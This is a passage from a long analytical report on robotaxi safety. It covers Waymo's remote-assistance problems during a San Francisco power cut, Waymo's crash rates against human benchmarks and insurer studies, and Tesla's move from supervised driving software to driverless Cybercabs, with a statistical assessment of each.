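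During those 11 hours, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. That count includes ordinary traffic delays, though some accounts mistake it for the number of stranded cars. In over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

The city's records show that a small number of stuck cars can disrupt emergency services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) listed 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six the previous Saturday. A Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another was blocking the way when firefighters reached the burning substation at about 2:20 pm, well before Waymo says its problems began. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one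 call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there have more information and ask for fewer confirmations. In March 2026 it told city supervisors that it had created a system to rank problems by urgency, but it would not say when it would increase its capacity to respond.

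These changes address the requests that caused the backlog, but many cars can need help at the same time for other reasons. Walford reported that gridlock involving Waymo cars in San Francisco on 4 July 2026 required towing. After the power cut, Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could damage mobile networks as well as traffic lights, and hundreds of cars might then try to pull over at once.

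### Was the driver removed or moved out of sight?

Karpathy told Patel that self-driving companies had moved the person out of sight rather than removing them. Waymo's figures show that this is wrong in terms of hours worked. Waymo has 70 remote staff on duty at all times, which comes to 11,760 hours of work a week. Its cars drive four million miles a week, which takes about 267,000 hours at 15 mph. Even if each person on duty spent every minute attending to a single car, the staff could cover only 4.4% of those driving hours.

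Waymo would have needed about 1,600 people on duty to give each of its cars on the road a remote driver. China's regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three cars, according to Human Progress, though they have since loosened the rule. At the earlier ratio, Waymo would have needed more than 500 people.

Karpathy has a better case if he means that people still make some of the hardest decisions. In *Rethinking “driverless cars”*, Marcus objected in 2023 that comparisons between human drivers and self-driving cars left out this human contribution. Waymo's crash record likewise reflects both its software and its remote staff. Scott reported in *Self-Driving Cars May Always Need Human Attention, Cruise CEO Says* that Vogt thought the need for people might never disappear.

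The service also depends on people more than the share of time they spend helping suggests. On 20 December, most of Waymo's cars could cross a dark intersection, but those waiting for a worker's confirmation helped bring the city's service to a halt.

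## What the crash data show about driverless cars

Waymo's driverless cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on comparable streets. Over the 271.3 million miles they drove to the end of June 2026, their rate was 0.67 per million miles, 82% below the human benchmark of 3.77. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes that seriously injure or kill someone. These figures depend heavily on the human benchmark, because nobody records human crashes as thoroughly as federal rules require companies to record driverless ones.

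### Building a fair comparison

Since July 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes that happen while a car is driving itself or within 30 seconds afterwards. Until June 2025, the order covered damage of any size, and one company reported a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park. NHTSA estimates that human drivers do not report 60% of their property-damage crashes or 32% of their injury crashes to the police. Comparing raw counts of reported crashes would therefore make driverless cars look much worse than they are.

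*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023), written by Waymo employees, describes the method the company still largely uses. The method starts with police records of human drivers' injury crashes and corrects for crashes missing from those records. If 32% of injury crashes are missing, the true number is 1/(1 − 0.32), or 1.47 times the recorded number. Without this correction, Waymo's overall advantage on injuries would shrink from 82% to 74%.

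They also count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. In 2022, American police reported 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo's rate is the number of its cars in crashes divided by only the miles its own cars drove, so the comparable human rate is 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

The human crash figures cover passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways, in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo has since adjusted them for where in a city its cars drive. If its cars do a tenth of their driving in one district, that district's human crash rate gets a tenth of the weight in the benchmark.

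Comparisons with human drivers don't work well for minor crashes. Human drivers in San Francisco have 10.5 crashes of any kind per million miles according to corrected police records, but 64.9 according to a study that recorded ride-hailing drivers with sensors. The two estimates differ by 0.8 nines, which is more than Waymo's advantage over human drivers on injuries. Kusano and colleagues called their comparison of minor crashes inconclusive, and safety researchers focus instead on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags.

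### Waymo's results

Multiplying the rates by 271.3 million miles gives the number of crashes behind each percentage.

| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Crashes expected of human drivers | Reduction | Nines better than humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 0.75 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 0.74 |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 1.3 |

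Based on the 183 injury crashes, Waymo's advantage over human drivers is between about 0.7 and 0.8 nines, if the benchmark is right. Its advantage in serious crashes is much less certain because there were only three, and chance alone could put it anywhere from 0.8 to 2 nines. Waymo is therefore clearly better than human drivers at avoiding serious crashes, but it may not be better by a full nine.

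### What the insurers found

Human drivers don't report every crash. To account for this, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a group that car insurers fund, removed the driverless crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported, rather than adding the missing human crashes.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started with 1,692 federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024, which described 977 separate incidents. They dropped incidents that happened on private land, under manual control or without a real crash. They then read the description of each of the remaining 736 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159, and 64 of those involved a driverless Waymo.

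Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is 68% fewer (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%), or half a nine. The reduction in injury crashes was 81%, very close to Waymo's own figure.

| Area | Waymo's driverless miles | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's rate per million miles | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
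| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | About 4% more |

The Austin result says almost nothing about safety there. Human drivers would have had 1.9 crashes over the same distance and Waymo had two.

The San Francisco results are more puzzling, because Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, compared with the 35% reduction that Teoh and colleagues found. Part of the gap comes from the type of crash, since they found 76% fewer when they counted only injury crashes. Most of the rest comes from the human benchmark. They used a rate of 1.27 injury crashes per million miles for a region that includes Oakland and the suburbs. Police records for San Francisco itself, where Waymo did most of its local driving,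 give a rate of 3.98. Correcting for unreported crashes raises that to 5.8, and Waymo's current benchmark, which adjusts for district, is 6.71. Waymo's benchmark area more closely matches where its cars drove, so the 35% probably understates its advantage in the city.

The researchers' judgement of which crashes people would report is also open to question. They thought their count might be too high, because police appear in the federal records for only 68% of the crashes they judged reportable. But police also appear in the records for 16% of the much larger number of crashes they rejected. By these shares, the police were involved in about 180 of the 736 crashes, somewhat more than the 159 the researchers kept. If the same shares hold for driverless Waymos, counting every crash with police involvement would reduce their advantage from 68% to about 59%.

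Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, and Waymo staff studied liability claims, which people make when they blame a car's operator for their losses. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports the study's counts. Over 25.3 million driverless miles, Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for injuries. These rates were 88% and 92% lower than those for human drivers in the same areas. They were 86% and 90% lower than the rates for people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have newer safety features. The injury result is based on only two claims, compared with about 25 expected for human drivers over the same distance.

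### Monitoring by the federal government

IIHS and Swiss Re could study Waymo only because it publishes its mileage. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, so Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise, Zoox or any other company.

Waymo's results should not be taken as typical of driverless cars. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared early services in San Francisco, using mileage the companies had filed in California. Waymo had 14.1 crashes of any severity per million miles, about the same as the 15.5 for human Uber drivers. Cruise had 58.6 during its pilot and 63.9 after it began full commercial service. Each company had driven only about a million miles or less, but Cruise's rate was four times Waymo's.

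Even for Waymo, outsiders have trouble finding the mileage for a particular period. Jang's pricing paper estimated that Waymo had 10.15 reported crashes per million miles in Austin and 2.90 in Phoenix between June 2025 and April 2026. It assumed 7.3 million miles in Austin over those eleven months, based on the city's share of earlier driving. Waymo's published totals imply that its cars drove about 10 million miles there in the first half of 2026 alone, so the estimated Austin rate is probably much too high.

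Teoh and colleagues want companies to report their miles every month by location, separating driverless from supervised driving. They also want one complete record per crash and a clear distinction between remote driving and remote advice. Researchers now have to remove duplicates and read accounts that companies have partly blacked out, which will become impractical as fleets grow. IIHS president David Harkey said in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the federal system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

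### Crashes that other drivers cause

Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies greatly with the type of crash. Over 271.3 million miles, human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15, an improvement of 1.4 nines. For front-to-rear injury crashes, the numbers are 169 and 88, an improvement of only 0.3 nines. These crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

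Teoh and colleagues found 15 front-to-rear crashes between a driverless Waymo and one other vehicle. The Waymo was in front in 13 of them, so the other vehicle probably ran into it. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found the same pattern across all the companies that report to NHTSA. The paper compares the mix of crash types instead of crash rates, so it needs no mileage data. An AI model sorted descriptions of 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024 into the categories that federal researchers use for human crashes. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers, at 23–46% of the human share. For single-vehicle crashes, the figure was 19–56%. In the more serious rear-end collisions, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12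 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind, while for human drivers the two are equally common.

The model put only 74% of the crashes Jang could check in the right category. It was much worse at telling who hit whom from the companies' descriptions, recognising 7 of the 26 crashes in which contact data showed that the self-driving car did the hitting. Jang therefore used the contact data for the rear-end result.

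In the IIHS data, other drivers hit Waymos from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars, although with 13 crashes the true rates could be equal. This gives little support to the idea that driverless cars could cause rear-end collisions by braking sharply.

Waymo's advantage looks larger when only the crashes its cars cause are counted. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of its 64 crashes, or 0.2 per million miles. If every human crash has one main contributor, human drivers in those areas cause roughly two per million miles, so Waymo is about one nine better. The liability claims in the Swiss Re study show similar improvements, of 0.9 nines for property damage and 1.1 for injuries. Both estimates are based on few events, and the judgements about cause rely on Waymo's own descriptions.

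Other drivers' mistakes also limit how far Waymo's overall injury-crash rate can fall. If Waymo eliminated every injury crash except the 88 front-to-rear collisions, it would be only 1.1 nines better than human drivers. Its software could improve by several more nines on the crashes it causes while the overall rate improves by less than one.

### Did the rate keep falling?

Waymo's injury figures show hardly any gain in nines since 2023, although Karpathy's rule implies that a company that keeps working should keep gaining them. Kusano and colleagues found 0.6 injury crashes per million miles over the first 7.1 million driverless miles, compared with a benchmark of 2.80, a reduction of 80%, or 0.70 nines. The June 2026 figure is an 82% reduction, or 0.75 nines. Almost all the miles in the newer figure were driven after the first study, so a large improvement since then would show up in it.

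The first figure was very uncertain, however, because it rested on about four crashes. The true rate in 2023 could have been anywhere from 0.15 to 1.4 per million miles, so it may have halved since then or risen several times over. Waymo (2023) announced a reduction of 85% for the same driving, which the published paper later revised to 80%. That revision lowered the estimate by 0.12 nines, more than twice the apparent gain since 2023.

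Waymo has also moved into places where crashes are more common. Phoenix, where human drivers have the lowest injury crash rate of Waymo's main cities, accounted for about 73% of its driverless miles through 2023 but only 34% by June 2026. Applying today's rates for each city to the earlier mix of cities gives Waymo 0.59 injury crashes per million miles, almost exactly what Kusano and colleagues found. That is 81% below the human benchmark, which would be 3.2 for the same mix. The change of cities therefore explains why both rates went up, but not why Waymo's advantage stayed about the same.

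This calculation doesn't fully account for changes in where cars drive within a city. A company that expands from quiet streets into a busy downtown may need better software just to keep its crash rate level, and the adjustment for district corrects for only part of the added difficulty.

The data on airbag crashes are mixed. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* reported 13 such crashes in 44 million miles in Phoenix and San Francisco through 2024, 83% below the human benchmark, and the figure for June 2026 is 82%. But a worked example on Waymo's data page uses a count of 34 crashes in 71.1 million miles. If that count is right, the crash rate after those 71.1 million miles was only half as high. However, the count is hard to reconcile with the 13 crashes in the first 44 million miles unless Waymo had an unusually bad few months or much higher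 rates in its other cities.

The yearly figures from Teoh and colleagues are more encouraging. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, a gain of 0.17 nines, and it fell in both Phoenix and San Francisco. With only 16 crashes in the first year and 47 in the second, the drop could be due to chance. The IIHS researchers put more weight on how little has changed since 2017, when two of them found that Google's test cars, with drivers at the wheel, crashed 64% less often than people. They took the similar result in 2026 as a sign that Waymo had kept its level of safety while expanding.

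Waymo's level of safety is thus much better established than its rate of improvement. A better measure of whether Waymo is still adding nines of reliability would compare successive releases of its data one city at a time and separate out the crashes in which another driver hit the Waymo.

### Deaths, freeways and empty cars

Waymo has not driven far enough to settle whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Human drivers in the four areas that IIHS studied were involved in one fatal crash per 45 million miles. IIHS found no fatal crashes for Waymo in 50 million miles, but human drivers would have been involved in only about one over that distance.

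Human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over the 271.3 million miles that Waymo's cars drove. Waymo doesn't publish fatal crashes separately, but it includes them among its three crashes with serious injury or death, so by its count it had at most three. Drivers with the human rate of fatal crashes would have three or fewer over that distance about 15% of the time. Waymo also cites a simulation of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The simulation is useful evidence about how the software responds to known dangers, but it can't reveal new kinds of fatal mistake that a driverless car might make.

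The comparison also leaves out freeways, where 22% of the human drivers' crashes in the police records happened. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a separate analysis. Its safety record on city streets is therefore of little help to California's regulators, who must decide when its cars may return to the freeway.

Empty cars make the injury figures look better than the driving alone would justify. A Waymo on its way to pick somebody up has nobody inside to get hurt, and 31 of the 64 cars in the IIHS sample were empty. At least 81% of the crashes with empty cars injured nobody, compared with 55% of those with people on board. Driverless crashes injure somebody less often than human crashes do, and Jang calculated that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference.

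If all 64 cars had carried passengers and had the injury pattern of the occupied ones, there would have been about 40% more injury crashes. Applying that increase to Waymo's current rate would reduce its advantage from 82% to about 75%, or 0.6 nines. Waymo replies that airbags open whether or not anybody is in the car, and that airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes. This is a good reason to think most of the advantage comes from avoiding crashes. Having fewer people at risk is also a benefit, unless the empty driving adds so much traffic that it causes crashes elsewhere.

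### Who produces the evidence

Waymo employees chose the benchmarks and wrote the company's main safety papers, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo notes that journals reviewed the papers and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculations. The IIHS study is stronger evidence because its researchers used a different method and reached a similar result for injuries.

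Even that study depended on Waymo for its mileage figures and crash descriptions. Jang found that such descriptions can leave out details recorded elsewhere in the report. Across all companies, 512 crash reports named a police agency in a separate field. The AI model classed 240 of these crashes as too minor to report to the police, and in 237 of those, the written description never mentioned the police. Researchers who rely on these descriptions will miss some crashes that a human driver would have reported. Hiding an injury would be much riskier for a company, since NHTSA can investigate and the injured person can complain.

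### Failures without a crash

Waymo leaves out incidents in which nothing touched its car, because police databases don't count an untouched vehicle as part of a crash either. This makes the comparison consistent, but it also means that Waymo's rate excludes crashes in which a driverless car stops suddenly and causes two other vehicles to collide.

Crash data also leave out dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. None of the 24 school bus violations in Austin counts as a crash, and neither does a car that blocks an ambulance or drives between cones into a closed lane. Waymo says it judges each software release against a wider set of safety requirements before putting it on the road. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that a crash rate below the human average does not by itself show that a car is free of unreasonable risk. A rare fault can endanger children many times before it injures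 one, and the injury rate will not change until then.

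## Tesla's route from driver assistance to robotaxis

Tesla first sold supervised driving software to car owners, then used their driving to improve it, and removed the human last, whereas Waymo began with driverless rides in one suburb and expanded from there. Tesla first carried robotaxi passengers without a safety monitor in January 2026, more than five years after Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix. 吴 (2026) reported in *事故最少、车却越来越少，特斯拉Robotaxi到底怎么了？* that owners had driven more than 10 billion miles with Tesla's supervised software by May. That is about 37 times the distance Waymo's driverless cars had covered by the end of June.

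Owners at the wheel could catch most mistakes, so Tesla could sell its software years before a car could drive alone. It could also collect recordings from roads all over the country, but these supervised miles gave little evidence of how its cars would perform with nobody there to correct them.

### Cameras and a single network

Tesla has never fitted lidar to the cars it sells, and in 2021 it began to drop radar. Its software estimates distances from camera images. It also detects lanes, signs and signals as the car drives, instead of taking them from a detailed map.

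Until about 2023, Tesla's neural networks turned camera images into a description of the car's surroundings, and mostly hand-written code determined what the car did. Version 12 of Full Self-Driving, which reached customers in early 2024, replaced most of that code for city streets with a single network. The network takes in camera video and outputs commands for steering, accelerating and braking. Engineers call this approach end-to-end learning. Tesla trains the network on recordings of people driving.

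Tesla's engineers, like Waymo's, fix a failure by retraining on examples of the right behaviour. But the cause of a mistake is harder to trace in a single network than in written rules.

Tesla gets many of its examples of rare situations from owners' cars. A situation that arises once per 100 million miles has come up about 100 times in 10 billion miles of supervised Tesla driving, compared with about three times in Waymo's driverless miles. Tesla can learn from such a situation only if the car records it, for instance because the owner took over.

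### From Autopilot to the Cybercab

- October 2015: Tesla switches on Autopilot, a level 2 system that keeps a car in its lane and controls its speed.
- October 2016: Tesla announces that all its new cars have the hardware for full self-driving, and sells the software as an option to be delivered later.
- October 2020: a small group of owners receives a beta version that drives on city streets. Two years later Tesla opens it to every buyer of the option in North America.
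- June 2025: Tesla starts a robotaxi service in Austin with about a dozen cars, each with a safety monitor on board, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026).
- 22 January 2026: Tesla begins to remove the monitors.
- July 2026: driverless service reaches six cities in Texas and Florida.
- September 2026: the public can ride in the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, in Austin.

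Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had repeatedly forecast earlier dates. Even in 2026, the number of cities at first grew much faster than the number of cars. In mid-July, 吴 found 17 driverless Teslas in Austin, 4 in Dallas and 1 in Houston. Musk had acknowledged in April that safety validation was limiting the expansion.

Mileage then grew quickly.

| Date in 2026 | Total driverless miles |
|---|---|
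| 22 July | 380,000 |
| 3 September | 1 million |
| End of September | Nearly 2 million |
| 18 October | 3.1 million |

*Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports the September milestone, and DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), a short summary of Tesla's first robotaxi safety report, gives the October total. The total doubled about once a month over those three months.

In the week to 18 October, Tesla's cars drove 438,000 driverless miles in Austin. Musk declared victory over Waymo, which had averaged about 406,000 a week there in the second quarter. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, noted that this compared Tesla's best week with Waymo's average from months earlier. Nationally, Tesla's best week was 558,000 miles, a seventh of Waymo's weekly average of 3.90 million.

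On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles. In *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, Kothari could not establish whether this included supervised driving. If all 10 million were driverless, the fleet must have averaged about 1.1 million miles a week since mid-October, twice its best week before that. That is possible at its recent rate of growth, but the total may well include miles driven with safety monitors.

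The size of Tesla's robotaxi fleet depends on what is counted. On 17 November, Tesla had 1,507 driverless vehicles on the Texas register and Waymo had 1,321, according to IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). But a registered car does not necessarily carry passengers. Hale's *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (2026) reported that Tesla had registered 1,107 Cybercabs in the state by late November and that riders had spotted 518 of them. Kothari cites a crowd-sourced total of more than 1,300 Tesla robotaxis of all types.

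At the start of December, Cybercabs carried passengers only in Austin and Dallas, with service in Miami due to start on the 10th. Tesla's ride-hailing cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still had human drivers, as state rules required. In October, Tesla said that private customers might receive Cybercabs by the end of the year, but Dow (2026) objected in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that customers would not be able to use the cars.

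### What 380,000 miles can establish

On 22 July 2026 Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI software, told investors that the company's robotaxis had driven 380,000 miles without a monitor and with "zero notable incidents". He said this showed that safe driving does not need lidar, radar or detailed maps (Fox Business, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*).

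If "notable" means a crash with an injury, then by the rule of three, driving 380,000 miles without one rules out only rates above 7.9 injury crashes per million miles, about twice Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77. A car that crashed at the benchmark rate would have had a 24% chance of the same record. Live in the Future's *Tesla’s Robotaxi Drove 380,000 Miles With Zero Incidents* put the chance at 35%, using an older benchmark of 2.78. The table adds the 3.1 million miles Tesla had reached by October.

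| Event | Chance that a car at the human rate has none in 380,000 miles | Chance that it has none in 3.1 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with an injury | 24% | Less than 0.01% |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 92% | 52% |
| Death | 99.6% | 97% |

The July figure was therefore too small to show that Tesla's cars were safer than human drivers, let alone as safe as Waymo's. By October the distance was long enough to compare rates of injury crashes, but still far too short to compare rates of serious ones.

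The record also included crashes. Elluswamy said the only reports involved others hitting a stationary Tesla, but he did not define "notable". Motorhead later counted three driverless crashes a month in the federal data for May, June and July, so at least six had happened before the call. In August a passenger filmed a driverless Tesla edging forward, backing up and then driving through a row of plastic posts, according to TechRadar's *Tesla’s Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards*.

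### The federal crash reports

Motorhead counted 24 crashes involving Tesla's driverless cars through September in nearly 2 million miles, or about 12 per million. Allowing for chance alone, the true rate could be anywhere from 8 to 18. Waymo reported 6.0 per million in California in the third quarter, counting any contact. 吴 found 191 federal reports from Waymo between mid-April and mid-July, or about 4 per million miles nationwide at its usual weekly mileage. Tesla's driverless cars therefore probably crash two or three times as often per mile as Waymo's. But the two companies drive in different places, and these counts include many light contacts and crashes that other drivers caused.

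Tesla's record on injuries is better. Motorhead found one driverless crash that injured someone, who went to hospital. One such crash in 2 million miles means the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 2.4 per million. Tesla's own report estimated that human drivers would have nine injury crashes in 3.1 million miles, or 2.9 per million, so its cars are safer than people by that benchmark. But Waymo's human benchmark for Phoenix is 1.95 per million, which is below 2.4. The lower benchmark may be fairer, because Reuters reported that Tesla's service in several cities kept to less busy neighbourhoods outside the centre. Tesla's robotaxis probably cause fewer injuries than human drivers would on the same roads, but the data to September don't prove it.

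According to DoNews's summary of its report, Tesla counted no injuries up to 18 October and said that no car had hit a pedestrian or cyclist. The injury count conflicts with Motorhead's unless Tesla defines an injury more narrowly than the federal form does. Waymo's data imply that human drivers would injure about 1.8 pedestrians and cyclists over that distance, so an average driver would have about a one in six chance of injuring none.

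The Cybercab's record is harder to interpret. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes four driverless crashes in Austin and four in versions with a steering wheel and a human supervisor. It reports that a 5 mph crash in Austin caused a minor injury that needed hospital treatment. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* instead says that both injury crashes happened in faster tests with a driver on board. A crash rate can't be calculated from the eight crashes without the Cybercab's own mileage.

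### Checking the critics' calculations

Critics began calculating crash rates while Tesla still had monitors in every car. In autumn 2025, Electrek divided 250,000 miles by the number of crashes then known and got one crash per 62,500 miles, which implies four crashes. Electrek later listed seven crashes by the end of September, so the true rate was closer to one per 36,000 miles. Recent federal data are always incomplete, so any crash rate based on them will be too low.

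The comparison with human drivers has the opposite flaw, because Tesla has to report crashes that few drivers would take to the police, such as reversing into something at 6 mph. Electrek compared nine Tesla crashes in 500,000 miles with one police-reported crash over the same distance for human drivers. When the IIHS researchers screened federal reports of driverless crashes, they judged that only 22% were police-reportable. If the same share applied to Tesla, its rate would be about 3.9 per million miles, close to the 3.48 they found for human drivers in Austin. Tesla's share may be higher, since the federal reporting rules stopped covering the most trivial damage in June 2025.

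EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) compared 14 robotaxi crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles with Tesla's benchmark of one minor collision per 229,000 miles for human drivers. The arithmetic is correct, but the mileage is extrapolated. The comparison also assumes that Tesla counts human drivers' minor collisions as thoroughly as it must report robotaxi crashes.

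In May 2026 Tesla released the details of 17 robotaxi crashes that it had kept confidential. 吴 found that other drivers were to blame for most of them, often for running into a stopped Tesla. In others, the Tesla reversed into a pole, scraped a trailer hitch or hit a metal chain across a car park entrance, which suggests that the cars had trouble judging the position of nearby objects. Remote operators were driving in some of the rest.

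### Why supervised miles are weak evidence

Tesla's best-known safety figures cover its customers' driving. In the third quarter of 2024, customers using Autopilot had one crash per 7.08 million miles, compared with one per 1.29 million in Teslas driven without it and about one per 670,000 for all American drivers, as Teslarati reported. A year later, the Autopilot figure was one crash per 6.36 million miles, according to Fortune (2026).

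Factors other than Autopilot's driving ability explain much of its apparent full nine of improvement over the average driver (7.08 million miles per crash versus 670,000). Owners use Autopilot heavily on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, and their cars are newer than average. Most importantly, each of those cars had a human ready to take over.

Suppose the software alone would crash f times per mile and the driver prevents a share h of those crashes. The supervised crash rate is then f × (1 − h), while the driverless rate is f. One crash per 6.36 million supervised miles is consistent with very different software:

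| Share of crashes the driver prevents | Miles per crash with no driver |
|---|---|
| None | 6.36 million |
| 90% | 636,000 |
| 99% | 63,600 |
| 99.9% | 6,360 |

More supervised miles make the estimate of the supervised rate more precise but don't help estimate h. The share also changes over time, because people pay less attention as the software gets better. The supervised record may therefore get safer when the software has barely improved, or less safe when it has improved a lot.

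Driverless miles measure f directly. Tesla's customer figures count crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or a similar restraint, and its October report recorded no airbag crashes in 3.1 million driverless miles. By the rule of three, the robotaxis' rate is therefore below about one per million miles. A few months of driverless service thus ruled out the last three rows, which billions of supervised miles could not do, but only for the streets where the robotaxis run and the modified software they use.

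Electrek noted that nobody outside Tesla knows how often the monitors in its robotaxis stepped in, so outsiders can't tell how many crashes they prevented. Motorhead counted 19 crashes with monitors on board. Live in the Future puts all robotaxi driving by July at 2.5 million miles. Subtracting the miles driven without a human in the car leaves about 2.1 million, or 9 crashes per million miles with a human, compared with 12 without one. The difference could easily be chance, and the mileage total may include Bay Area cars whose crashes Tesla reports separately.

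Outsiders can learn even less from customers' crashes. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, found that Tesla had filed nearly 4,000 federal reports of crashes under driver assistance, about 85% of the industry's total. Tesla probably also has the most miles driven under driver assistance, so the total alone doesn't show that its systems are dangerous. Tesla redacts the crash description, the software version and whether the road was inside the system's operating domain. Without the software versions, nobody outside Tesla can use these crashes to test Karpathy's rule.

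Motorhead found 950 crashes with airbags deployed in the first nine months of 2026. Such crashes rose 186% from the year before off the highway and 160% on it. City driving grew from 36% to 42% of miles over roughly the same period. As with Waymo's disengagement score, a shift to harder roads can hide improvement in the software.

### More data or more sensors?

Karpathy told Patel that Waymo's many sensors had given it an early start, but that Tesla had the more scalable strategy. As Tesla's former head of self-driving, he is hardly neutral, but his argument is serious. Cheap cars can be deployed widely, so they encounter more rare cases, and a network that interprets the road as it drives doesn't need a new map for each city. Elluswamy expects the time needed to launch in a new city to "trend towards zero".

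Paxton (2026), in *Cybercab Scale-up*, finds some support for this in Autopilot's use in many countries and in a 90-day, 90-city drive by Wayve, a British company with a similar approach. Those cars had a human at the wheel, so the examples show that the early nines transfer easily between cities, but not whether the later ones do.

The case for more sensors is that one can detect what another misses. The chance that a car with cameras and lidar misses an object is the chance that the cameras miss it times the chance that the lidar then misses it too. If lidar detects nine in ten of the objects that the cameras miss, it cuts misses tenfold, which adds a whole nine. Lidar can detect these objects because it measures distance directly and works in the dark. The gain is smaller if the same conditions, such as heavy rain, impair both. Extra sensors also produce false alarms, and the software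 has to decide which sensor to rely on when they disagree.

If failures follow the power law described earlier, having 37 times the miles would add 1.6 nines with an exponent of 1 and 0.8 nines with an exponent of 0.5. On these rough assumptions, the advantage from more data is about the same size as the advantage from lidar. Lidar, however, helps only when a car fails to detect something. Waymo's cars detected the school buses but made the wrong decision, a type of mistake that more examples might correct and another sensor would not. But each supervised mile provides less information than a driverless one, because the owner often takes over before the consequences of the software's mistake can be seen.

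Waymo offered driverless rides before Tesla did, but it had also started earlier. Google's project, which became Waymo, took 10 years to reach driverless rides for selected customers, and Tesla took just over 10 from the release of Autopilot. Tesla had an easier start, though, because much better neural networks were available and it could follow Waymo's example. When Tesla passed 10 billion supervised miles, the amount Musk had said it needed for safe driverless operation, it had only about 20 driverless cars on the road.

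The record so far suggests that Waymo's approach is the faster way to driverless service with proven safety. Tesla has also carried passengers in camera-only cars with no human supervisor on board, which refutes the strongest claim against it, that this couldn't be done. It is still unclear whether Tesla's approach scales better. Its driverless mileage has grown much faster than Waymo's in 2026, but from a much smaller base, and it hasn't yet shown that its crash rate can match Waymo's in dense city centres.

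Comparing Tesla with Waymo cannot isolate the effect of lidar, because the companies also differ in maps, software, staff and streets. A fairer test would run the same software on the same roads with and without lidar. The companies have also become more alike. Waymo has reduced its number of sensors and moved to a learned model, while Tesla launches city by city and relies on remote staff.

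## What it cost and which companies gave up

Tesla's customers paid for its software while they still had to supervise it, and AI companies sell models on similar terms. A company that offers only driverless rides has to pay for nearly all its nines of reliability before it collects its first driverless fare. At 99.9%, as at 90%, it can carry passengers with a safety driver on board, but it loses money on every trip because it pays for both the driver and the sensors.

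Suppose a robotaxi needs five nines of reliability per mile, and each nine takes two years and $2 billion. After six years the company has three nines, has spent $6 billion and has earned almost nothing. If its investors expect a return of 10% a year, the business has to be worth $15.9 billion when it opens, after ten annual payments of $1 billion. If the last nine takes two years longer than planned, total spending rises by a fifth, to $12 billion, but the business has to be worth $21.4 billion, a third more.

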